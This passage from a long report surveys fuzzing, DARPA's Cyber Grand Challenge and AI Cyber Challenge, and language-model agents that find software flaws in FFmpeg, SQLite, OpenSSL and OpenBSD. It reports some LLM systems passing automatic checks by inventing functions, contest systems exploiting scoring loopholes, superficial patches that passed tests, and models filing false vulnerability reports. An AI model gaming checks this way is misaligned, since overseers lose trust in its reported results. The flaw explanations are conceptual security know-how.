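These numbers are small compared with the thousands of vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing has found, though Google expected more among its unsorted results. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) found that some language-model systems wrote targets that passed the automatic checks by inventing functions, so the fuzzer was not testing the real program. An improved method that rejects such targets found 15 new vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

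### Conditions that random changes almost never meet

Running a line of code does not test it with every value. The GitHub researcher gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without finding a problem. The function divides by a number that becomes zero only when a field in the request equals 4,312, and the fuzzer got no feedback that a value such as 4,300 was close.

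The sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg is a harder case of the same kind. It is in the code that decodes H.264, a common video format. An H.264 file divides each frame into one or more slices, each a run of 16 × 16 pixel blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes uses pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to.

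Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, the largest number a 16-bit entry can hold, to mark positions that do not yet belong to a slice. The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. If a frame contains 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last is number 65,535. When the decoder reaches a block in that slice at the edge of the frame, it looks up a neighbour that does not exist, finds 65,535, and treats the neighbour as part of the same slice. It then writes outside the buffer. Carlini and colleagues trace the marker to 2003 and the vulnerability to a restructuring of the code in 2010.

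Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) reports that the fuzzing service began testing FFmpeg in its first months and had found 17 vulnerabilities there by May 2017. According to Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, automated tools had "hit" one FFmpeg flaw five million times without catching it. A coverage-guided fuzzer benefits from running a line for the first time, but not from running it again in the same way.

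AFL's counts of repeated jumps do not help much either. AFL treats a file with two slices as progress over a file with one, and recognizes a few more increases up to 128, but it treats 200 slices and 40,000 slices the same. No branch in the program behaves differently until the last slice arrives, so AFL cannot detect progress toward it. Some newer fuzzers record the numbers a program compares and copy them into the file, but the decoder counts the slices itself, so the file contains no slice number to change.

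AFL's time-saving methods make such a file even less likely. It trims every file it keeps by deleting any part it can remove without changing the recorded jumps, which would tend to remove surplus slices. By default, it also abandons a run that takes more than about five times as long as usual. AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte, which leaves only 16 bytes for each of 65,536 slices.

The five million failed attempts are weak evidence of safety against an attacker who has read the code, because that attacker can deliberately build the single frame needed to trigger the flaw. If each attempt had been an independent random trial, together they would show with 95% confidence that the chance of triggering the flaw was below about one in 1.7 million per trial, but that limit applies only to random inputs. According to tosanjay, several other teams found the flaw again with language models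 that read the source code, but this was after Anthropic had published it and they could have known where to look.

Other flaws escape because fuzzers must keep runs short and inputs small. One error in libxml2 appears only when the input is larger than two gigabytes. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically allow each run a few milliseconds.

### Errors that cause no crash

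A fuzzer recognises a flaw by a crash, a hang or a sanitizer error. It will miss a flaw that gives one customer another customer's records, because the program does this without failing. Keller and colleagues compared the types of bug that OSS-Fuzz reported with the types of vulnerability in the same projects' CVE records, and only 9.2% of the fuzzing bugs matched. The CVE records included errors in permissions, password handling and cryptography, which the researchers could not match to any kind of crash.

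The comparison is rough, since most bugs found by fuzzing are not vulnerabilities and people seldom request CVE records for those that are. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of their 23,907 reports to a CVE record. Fuzzing can find a wrong result if whoever writes the fuzz target adds a check for the correct result, and OSS-Fuzz found an arithmetic error in OpenSSL in this period. But someone has to specify the correct result, and for a rule such as who may read which file, that can take as much thought as reviewing the code.

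### Did fuzzing favour defenders?

Carlini and colleagues argue that fuzzers ultimately helped defenders more than attackers. They acknowledge that fuzzers did let attackers find vulnerabilities faster, as people had feared early on. But fuzzers have since become a standard part of defence, and Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course after a difficult transition.

Cheap fuzzing probably favours the defender when a project has good targets and attentive maintainers, and much of the record supports this. OSS-Fuzz often catches a mistake within hours, before any release contains it, and keeps the report private while maintainers work on a fix. Keller and colleagues put the median time to write that fix at two days. Böhme and Falk's exponential law implies that an attacker who later runs the same fuzzers on a similar budget will find little.

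Before a project joined OSS-Fuzz, however, whoever fuzzed it first had the advantage. *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* (Gaynor) describes how a security engineer added these two related image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. OSS-Fuzz found security flaws in each within hours, and more than 425 across the two in all, although others had already fuzzed and audited both and one researcher thought the easy finds were gone. An attacker with enough computers could have found many of the same flaws earlier, and nobody knows whether one did.

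The service also publishes information that attackers can use. A report becomes public after 90 days even if the bug is unfixed, and it includes the input that triggers the bug. The unfixed bugs in Ding and Le Goues's sample had been open for a median of 437 days. Most were probably flaky or minor, but Ding and Le Goues note that attackers can use such bugs as an easy starting point. And because so few fixed vulnerabilities receive a CVE record, companies that rely on these records to decide what to update may unknowingly keep running a flawed version.

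The 13,000 repaired vulnerabilities are only those that defenders found. There is no matching public count for attackers, who have every reason to keep their finds private. Even when an attack is detected, it is rarely clear whether the attacker found the flaw with a fuzzer, found it by reading the code, or bought it. In its first five months, OSS-Fuzz reported at least one vulnerability that an independent researcher had also found, and Google knew about the overlap because the researcher came forward. The figures would be the same if an attacker had found any of the others and said nothing.

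## Contests between autonomous systems: the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

The fuzzing record covers only flaws that someone found and reported. In a contest, the organizers plant the flaws, so they can count how many the competitors missed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in August 2016, before language models could help with this work, and the AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025.

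### A simplified computer for machines to fight over

The Cyber Grand Challenge began with 104 teams, according to *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017), a set of slides by Davidson, whose team came second. In the qualifying event in June 2015, 28 teams had 24 hours to attack and repair 131 programs they had never seen. Together they found flaws in more than 99 of the programs (LegitBS, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, 2016). Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, where their computers played 96 rounds in just over nine hours (Lunge Technology, *Cyber Grand Challenge*).

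Each program was a small network service that the organizers had written with at least one flaw. Competitors received only the compiled code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA derived from Linux. DECREE offers far fewer services than Linux, and a program running on it cannot open a file. Given the same input, the program executes the same instructions every time. This made the programs easier for machines to analyse and let the organizers replay any attack.

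All seven teams ran copies of the same services. In each round, a system could attack its rivals' copies or replace its own copy with a patched one. To score, an attack had to include a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real. One kind of proof crashed the service while setting chosen values in two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the location of the next instruction. This stood in for taking over the machine. Another kind read four bytes from a secret area of memory, which stood in for stealing data. Rivals could download every patched program and look for remaining flaws.

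### When a patch costs more than it saves

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each service in each round, a system earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched service failed its tests, ran more than 5% slower or used more memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* is the number of rivals the system successfully attacked through that service. A perfect round was worth 400 points, while a system that did nothing earned 200, or 100 if a rival broke in.

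Installing a patch took the service offline for a round, so the team scored nothing for it in that round. Over ten rounds, a team that never attacks earns 2,000 points from a service if it leaves the service alone and nobody breaks in. If it installs a perfect patch in the opening round, it earns 9 × 200 = 1,800, so it comes out ahead only if rivals would otherwise have broken in during at least three rounds. If the patch also slows the service enough to cut availability to 0.8, the team earns 9 × 160 = 1,440, and the patch must prevent break-ins in at least six rounds to gain points. At an availability of 0.5, the team earns 900 points, less than the 1,000 it would get if it left the service unpatched and attackers broke in every round.

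Successful attacks were rare in the final. Price and colleagues report that competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, although all 82 contained flaws. In *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), a security engineer recalculated the scores from DARPA's data and found that a system that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points and come third. The winner earned 270,042, and perfect play would have earned 568,800. These totals imply that, on average, rivals broke into an unpatched service in about 18% of rounds. The do-nothing score may be too high, because some attacks that failed on patched services might have worked on unpatched ones.

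The rules also rewarded some behaviour that the organizers had not intended. One team's attacks ended in an infinite loop, which slowed the other services on the victim's machine. Another team hid an obvious buffer overflow in its patched programs that could be reached in common analysis tools but not on the contest's hardware, and rivals wasted attacks on it. The organizers had also padded each program with useless data and computation so that very small programs would not lose points for trivial increases. Teams learned to strip out the padding and used the room this freed for general protections instead of repairing the particular flaw.

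### Symbolic execution

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the Cyber Grand Challenge (DARPA, 2016). It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknowns in place of actual input. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number *x* and reaches faulty code only if 3*x* + 7 equals 12,943. A fuzzer that tries random numbers has about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching that code on each attempt. A symbolic executor keeps *x* as an unknown, records the condition at the branch, and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver returns *x* = 4,312.

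The difficulty with symbolic execution is the number of paths. At each branch that depends on the input, the executor has to consider both outcomes, so 30 independent branches in a row produce more than a billion paths. Loops add more branches every time they repeat. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) write in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that fuzzing scales but may not reach every path, while symbolic execution is precise but does not scale.

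When the fuzzer in a combined system stops making progress, the symbolic executor traces one of the fuzzer's saved inputs through the program and records the condition at each branch. It then reverses one condition, keeps those that came before it, and uses the solver to find an input that meets the resulting conditions. The fuzzer mutates that input to explore the code beyond the branch.

Symbolic execution can also help turn a crash into a proof of vulnerability. If the crashing input overwrites the address of the next instruction, the executor can compute how that address depends on the input bytes. The solver then searches for bytes that set the address to the required value and still lead the program to the crash. This fails when the solver cannot reverse a calculation between the input and the crash, as often happens with encryption.

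### Mayhem against machines and people

Mayhem's victory is weak evidence that it was the best at finding flaws. Davidson ranks it first of the seven for availability but sixth for both attack and defence. According to fuzyll, Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it took too long to receive data. It probably won because its patches did little damage and it had built up a lead before it stalled.

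The victory earned Mayhem a place in that week's capture-the-flag tournament at the DEF CON hacker conference, where human teams attack each other's services and defend their own. LegitBS, which ran the tournament, adopted DARPA's format that year so that a machine could take part. Mayhem came last of 15 with 72,047 points. The winning team, PPP, had 113,555, and the team just above Mayhem had 73,368. LegitBS notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at many times during the game.

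The narrow gap between Mayhem and the next team does not show that the two were nearly equal in skill. DARPA's scoring formula gives teams many points simply for keeping their services running, which would bring the scores closer together. The setting also suited Mayhem, which its makers had designed for DECREE. Davidson concluded that human teams easily beat the systems and that the systems missed many vulnerabilities. But the systems found and patched some famous flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes.

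### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. Competitors received the source code of real open-source programs in C and Java. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organizers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Several of these researchers are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They explain that the organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing them on known flaws but changing them so that language models could not simply recall the answers.

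In the August 2024 semifinal, nearly 40 systems examined altered versions of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. Together they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and found one real bug in SQLite (DARPA, 2024). The organizers had planted 59 flaws, according to programme manager Andrew Carney's slides (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), so the systems found 37% and patched 25%.

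Seven teams advanced to the final, which ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, and nobody could intervene in the systems once a round began. Some challenges gave a system 12 hours to search a whole project, while others gave it six hours to examine a recent change to a project.

Systems could submit four things for a flaw:

- a proof of vulnerability, which here meant an input that triggered a crash or sanitizer error when run through one of the project's fuzz targets;
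- a patch;
- a verdict on whether a warning about the code was genuine (the organizers sent out 13 warnings, five of them false);
- a bundle linking the items that concerned the same flaw.

A proof was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a verdict 1, and each lost up to half its value as the deadline approached. Correctly linking a proof to a patch added half of their combined points, and a wrong link subtracted the same amount. A system that immediately proved and patched a flaw and linked the two earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. Doing so halfway through the time allowed earned 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9.

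The organizers then multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of submissions that were right. A system with 90% of its submissions right lost almost none of its score, and one with 40% right lost 13%. The formula had no term for the speed of the patched program, so, unlike in 2016, a slow patch did not lower the score.

### How the seven systems worked

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. Five also had language models look for flaws directly. In a typical system, a model read the code and the fuzz target, picked out suspicious places and wrote a short Python script to build an input that might trigger a crash. If the input failed, the model tried again with the error report. The system also passed failed inputs to the fuzzers, because an input that almost triggers a crash is a good starting point for mutation.

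To write a patch, a model usually started from the proof and the crash report. The system rebuilt the program with the patch, checked that the proof no longer worked, ran the project's own tests, and sent any failure back to the model. Three teams also submitted some patches without a proof. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes three others, including the top two, as conservative teams that never took this risk.

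| System | Team | Main approach | Score | Spending | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | Many independent methods | 392.8 | $103,300 | Failed on one Java project |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | Fixed steps, cheaper models | 219.4 | $39,600 | Stopped after phase 3 of 7 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | Language-model agents | 210.7 | $31,800 | Stopped after phase 4; many wrong patches |
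| FuzzingBrain | All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate model strategies | 153.7 | $75,400 | Many wrong patches |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 53 cooperating components | 135.9 | $57,800 | Configuration fault |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly fuzzing | 105.0 | $39,800 | Bug in patch submission |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Fuzzing, several models | 9.6 | $7,800 | Ran out of resources and crashed |

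Atlantis, described in *ATLANTIS* (2025), was the only system that used symbolic execution to help its fuzzers. It also had eight different patching agents and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch. Team Atlanta found it easier to build several specialized agents than one that was good at everything, and reports that the small model GPT-4o-mini often did better than larger ones on its tasks. Theori (2025) describes its own system, RoboDuck, as the only finalist that could produce proofs from start to finish without fuzzing or symbolic execution.

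### Counting the results

According to Carney's slides from the prize ceremony, the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The correction raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

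Counts of the challenges also differ. Carney lists 53 challenges from 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues analyse 48 from 24. They leave out five challenges that had no fuzz targets and did not count towards the score. Four of the five were the only challenge from their project.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, one of which maintainers had independently found and patched at the same time. Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten projects. Neither source explains the difference, but DARPA published its count earlier, while maintainers were still reviewing the reports. More than half of the 25 were integer overflows or cases where a program ran out of memory, and only two are listed as buffer overflows.

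The seven systems together found 86% of the planted flaws, but Trail of Bits, which came second, found only 28 (44%) and patched 19 (Trail of Bits, 2025). That gap supports the point from the models of discovery that different methods find different flaws. The rise from 37% in the semifinal is hard to interpret because the AI models had improved and the final also used different projects, gave teams more freedom in how they ran their systems, and accepted patches for flaws a team had not proved itself.

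The average patch took 45 minutes, compared with two hours in the semifinal. Carney put the cost at about $152 per successful task, where a task is a proof, patch, verdict or bundle. At that rate, the $359,000 the teams spent in total would cover about 2,360 successes. But the point totals imply that at most about 700 successes scored, which puts the cost of each at $500 or more. The $152 figure may count duplicates, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it crashed. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 per patched flaw.

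### What separated the teams

Reliability decided the contest more than skill at finding flaws. Atlantis was ahead by the end of the second phase, but it gained most of its lead later, after its closest rivals had stopped working. *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), a talk by Trail of Bits, describes how its system Buttercup did best in the first practice round for about $1,000 but crashed in the second. Accuracy decided second place. RoboDuck had more points than Buttercup before penalties, but lost 16 points for wrong submissions and finished nine points behind.

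To judge how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues later tried basic tools on them. An ordinary set of parallel fuzzers, running for up to six hours on each relevant fuzz target, found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. For patching, they gave a proof of each flaw to two agents that used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly fixed 33 flaws for about $120 in model fees, and a simple agent built for patching correctly fixed 31 for about $222.

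These costs are tiny next to the $359,000 that the finalists spent, but the basic tools were given a much easier task. The researchers pointed the fuzzers at the right targets and gave the patching agents working proofs, and people then spent two working weeks checking the patches. Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques throughout the contest would have placed in the top three. An attacker or defender could therefore get a large part of a winning team's results without its engineering.

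The finalists found 22 flaws that the basic fuzzers missed, 14 of them in Java. Some could be triggered only by a valid PDF or spreadsheet with a particular structure inside it, and others only by text that would pass through compression or URL encoding in the right form. A language model can read the code and write a script that builds such inputs correctly, which fuzzing could not do. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was examining a recent change, which gave it a strong hint about where to look.

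Patches were less dependable than proofs. Human reviewers rejected 38% of the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check, and 46% of the simple agent's. Some patches stopped an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit instead of fixing its cause. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of the picture. Among the finalists, 84% of Atlantis's patches were accurate, as were 79% of Buttercup's, 32% of RoboDuck's and 23% of FuzzingBrain's.

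### Flaws that no system found

All seven systems missed the same nine planted flaws. Subtracting the counts suggests that the basic fuzzers could have found two of them. Some failures of this kind had mundane causes. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, produces 47 fuzz targets of 455 megabytes each, and building them exhausted the disk or memory on some systems. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, appeared only on the second run of the same input, so systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs.

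Two of the nine were in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. To reach them, an input had to pass through a calculation such as AES encryption followed by a text encoding. The models tried to do the arithmetic themselves and got it wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models should use tools to check such steps. Letting the model run the encryption code on its own data would avoid much of this problem, although a constraint solver would still struggle to reverse the encryption.

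Another four were in PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files. The organizers had put six flaws behind one fuzz target, and all six made the program hang or run out of memory. Hangs give little information about where they occur, so the systems could not easily tell the flaws apart. One flaw that was easy to trigger also kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach the flaws behind it. A person would temporarily fix that flaw and continue, but none of the seven systems did this.

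### Planted flaws and missing attackers

The 86% success rate is for flaws planted in the code for the contest. The organizers deliberately included several simple flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks (a proxy program) and systemd to test patching and the removal of duplicates. Five of the 63 flaws were the same mistake repeated in one function, and a few were back doors marked with the word "flag" that a patch could simply delete.

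Planted changes were also easier to search than real ones. Changes with a planted flaw altered between 163 and 1,407 lines, while the real changes, to which the organizers added no flaws, altered between 3,200 and more than a million. The systems found natural flaws in this software, but nobody knows how many they missed, so the contest gives no success rate for natural flaws.

The contest also left out much of the work of searching neglected software. Every scored challenge came with fuzz targets, whereas GStreamer's fuzz targets reached little of its code. A flaw had to cause a crash, a hang or a sanitizer error to count. This mostly excluded the silent errors that fuzzing also misses, though the Java sanitizers could detect some cases of a program opening the wrong file or running an attacker's command.

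No attackers took part in the AI Cyber Challenge. A proof had to trigger a fault but did not have to give control of the machine, so the results do not show how many flaws an attacker could have exploited. The organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs, but nobody studied the patches to find a way around them. Rivals could do that in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final, and Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced. Few attacks succeeded in that final, so this is weak evidence that the patches were sound.

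The prize rules required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Zhang and colleagues expect this to help defenders, because the systems repair flaws as well as find them. But an attacker can leave out the patching, which was less reliable than the flaw-finding in the contest. The released systems also need large cloud clusters, so they are hard to use for the small volunteer projects that DARPA hoped to protect.

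## Flaws that language models found in real software

Unlike the contest programs, software in ordinary use has no list of planted flaws to check a search against. When a language model finds a flaw in such software, the maintainers can confirm that it is real and new, but nobody knows how many others the model missed. People who publish these findings also seldom say how many attempts failed.

### How an agent searches

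A language model that searches for flaws usually works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold to search OpenBSD and FFmpeg. It starts a container, a sealed environment without internet access, that holds the target program and its source code. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins gets a 5. Copies of the model then examine one file each, starting with the highest rated.

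Each copy of the model gets a paragraph of instructions essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it. If the test fails, it can add debugging output, revise the hypothesis or drop it. It finishes with either no finding or a report that includes a proof of vulnerability and steps to reproduce the fault. A fresh copy of the model then judges whether the reported flaw is real and interesting, filtering out flaws that are technically valid but would matter to almost nobody.

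Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, published parts of a search of the database SQLite by its agent, Big Sleep, which ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team gave the agent a recent code change and asked it to look for related mistakes, because attackers often find variants of repaired flaws. The agent identified a possible error in how SQLite handled certain conditions in database queries, and adapted one of the developers' tests to check for it. The test failed because it needed an add-on that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then found a built-in substitute in the code and wrote a new query using it, which crashed the program.

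The crash came from a slightly different bug than the one the agent had been looking for. SQLite uses the column number −1 to mean a row's ID, and one function did not handle this case, so it could write to memory just before the start of an array. The agent's explanations had been vague before the crash, but afterwards it described the cause accurately.

Other scaffolds add structure to the same loop. Niels Provos, a security engineer, describes one in *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. The agents in his scaffold keep a journal on disk, so each can start with an empty memory and read what the others have tried. In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), Provos adds that each stage must end with a verdict from a fixed list, so a model cannot close an investigation by saying that the code looks fine.

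Bajaj and colleagues combined an agent with a fuzzer to search the Linux kernel and found about 200 distinct crashes. More than four years of continuous fuzzing had missed one of the flaws, because it appears only when two distant parts of the network code run at almost the same moment. A fuzzer gets no sign of progress until that happens. The agent identified related functions and focused the fuzzer on them.

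### Why memory errors are cheap to confirm

Language models can write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. For memory errors, a single run with a sanitizer shows whether the flaw is real. Writing past the end of a buffer is a mistake in any program, so a sanitizer can detect it without any information about what the programmer intended. Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg at the time of writing, and all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in Firefox were genuine.

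A sanitizer cannot show whether an attacker could cause the fault in practice. A model may call a function with values that the rest of the program would never pass. Provos's scaffold therefore tests a suspicious function alone, then with the code around it, and finally in the complete system.

Logic errors, which fuzzers also tend to miss, have no such universal check, because someone has to specify what the program should have done. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, writes a separate validator for each kind of web flaw where it can. Cross-site scripting, for example, lets an attacker run a script in other visitors' browsers. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes a validator for this flaw that opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW recommends such fixed checks over a language model's judgment, according to NYU's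 *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW still uses a language model as the validator in some cases.

Models find logic errors as well as memory errors. In early November, Anthropic (2026) listed 95 public CVE records on its disclosure dashboard for flaws its models had found. It labeled 65 of them memory errors. The rest included flaws that let an attacker bypass a login or forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The mix partly reflects where people looked, since Carlini and colleagues chose to concentrate on memory errors, in part because these are easy to verify.

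### Four early cases

Google Project Zero's account describes one "successful run" and doesn't give the number of other runs or false reports. The team also tried fuzzing with AFL, which didn't find the SQLite flaw in 150 processor-hours. The usual fuzz targets had either left out the faulty feature or contained an older version of it. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as its agent. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

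Sean Heelan, a security researcher, gave OpenAI's model o3 no tools at all, so o3 could only read code and answer. Heelan had already found one flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and used it as a test. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, describes running o3 a hundred times on the roughly 3,300 lines needed to understand that flaw. o3 found it in eight runs, reported no flaw in 66 and gave 28 false reports. (These counts add up to 102.)

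Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, and o3 found the known flaw in only one run out of a hundred. But its other reports included a flaw that Heelan had not known about. Two connections can share one login session, and if one of them logs off, the kernel may free a record that the other is still using. Heelan also learned from this report that their own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate.

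This experiment produced about 50 false reports for each true one. At ten minutes each, rejecting those 50 would take a person more than eight hours. A tool that ran the code might have filtered out many of them, although faults that depend on timing are hard to trigger on demand.

In 2025, XBOW's agent reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems. The agent had no access to source code. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and organizations had ruled on 886 of them when it published its figures. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) states that organizations judged 72% of the 886 to be genuine.

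That share includes 130 flaws that organizations had fixed, 303 they had accepted but mostly not fixed, and 208 duplicates of flaws already reported. New, genuine flaws made up 49% of the 886. Organizations marked another 209 as informative, though some were real flaws of a type their rules excluded. XBOW's staff reviewed every report before sending it, so the figures reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewers. XBOW does not say how many reports the staff rejected, or how many sites the agent searched without success.

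AISLE's system found all 12 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in its release of 27 January 2026. AISLE quotes a statement by Tomáš Mráz, OpenSSL's chief technology officer, confirming that AISLE reported all of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one jointly to AISLE and an outside researcher. OpenSSL rated one flaw high, one moderate and ten low. Three dated from 1998 to 2000. Fort (2026) explains in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that people choose the targets, the system searches them, and staff review reports and fixes for prominent projects.

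AISLE found all twelve flaws repaired in one OpenSSL release, but that doesn't measure its share of all the flaws in OpenSSL. A team that searched alone would have found 100% of the repaired flaws, however few there were. More teams were searching by the next release, in April, and Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* credits AISLE with five of the seven flaws repaired in that release. Anthropic independently reported one of those five, 63 days after AISLE did.

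| Case | Method | Attempts | False or rejected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite (Google Project Zero) | Agent with a debugger, starting from a recent change | One successful run described; total not given | Not given |
| Linux file sharing (Heelan) | Model reading 12,000 lines, no tools | 100 runs | About 50 for each true report |
| HackerOne (XBOW) | Agent with validators, then staff review | About 1,060 reports; searches not given | 28% of 886 |
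| OpenSSL (Fort) | Automated system, targets chosen by people | Not given | Not given |

### Thousands of findings at once

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, and 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and high or critical.

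Of the 1,752 findings checked, mostly by people outside Anthropic, 90.6% were real flaws, a large improvement on one true report in fifty. If those findings were a random sample, the share of real flaws among all 6,202 would almost certainly be within two percentage points of that figure. But the sample was probably not random, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings out for review first. The figure also does not cover the 16,817 findings that the model rated lower.

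Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its true-positive rate counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will not fix, perhaps because attackers cannot reach the code. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as true positives under this definition.

Maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examines Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among the findings that both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers know how people use their software, which gives their ratings some weight, though they rated only a small share of the findings. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, who received five findings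 and judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false.

Garrity doubts the high rate of true positives partly because the ledger then listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws entries to edit and refile them. A better reason for doubt is that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202.

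Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, accepts that the model finds many vulnerabilities but objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic does publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a document, for each finding it reports or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered them since. This guards against inventing findings afterwards, but the hashes don't show failed searches.

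### An error that survived 27 years of review

The best-known of these flaws was in code that Provos added to OpenBSD in 1998 to handle selective acknowledgement (SACK), a feature of TCP. Most internet traffic uses TCP to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. SACK lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, so if bytes 1–10 and 15–20 have arrived, the sender can resend just 11–14.

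OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. Each new acknowledgement can remove gaps from the list and add one at the end. The code that adds a gap assumes the list still has an entry to attach it to, so the machine crashes if one acknowledgement removes the only gap and adds another.

For that to happen, the first byte number in the acknowledged range must be no higher than the start of the gap but higher than every byte acknowledged so far. The gap starts below the highest acknowledged byte, so no ordinary number can meet both conditions. A reviewer who got this far could reasonably conclude the code was safe.

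TCP's numbers are not ordinary, because after about 4.3 billion the count returns to zero. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result is negative. With 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, the computer reads a result from 128 to 255 as a negative number by taking away 256. Take 10 as the start of the gap and 20 as the highest acknowledged byte:

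- 140 − 10 = 130, which the computer reads as −126, so 140 counts as below 10.
- 20 − 140 = −120, so 20 counts as below 140, and 140 counts as above 20.

The numbers form a circle, and 140 is on the far side from 10 and 20. The shorter way from 140 to 10 is forwards (126 steps), and the shorter way to 20 is backwards (120 steps). All the numbers from 138 to 148 pass both tests. If the two reference numbers were 10 and 11, only 138 and 139 would pass.

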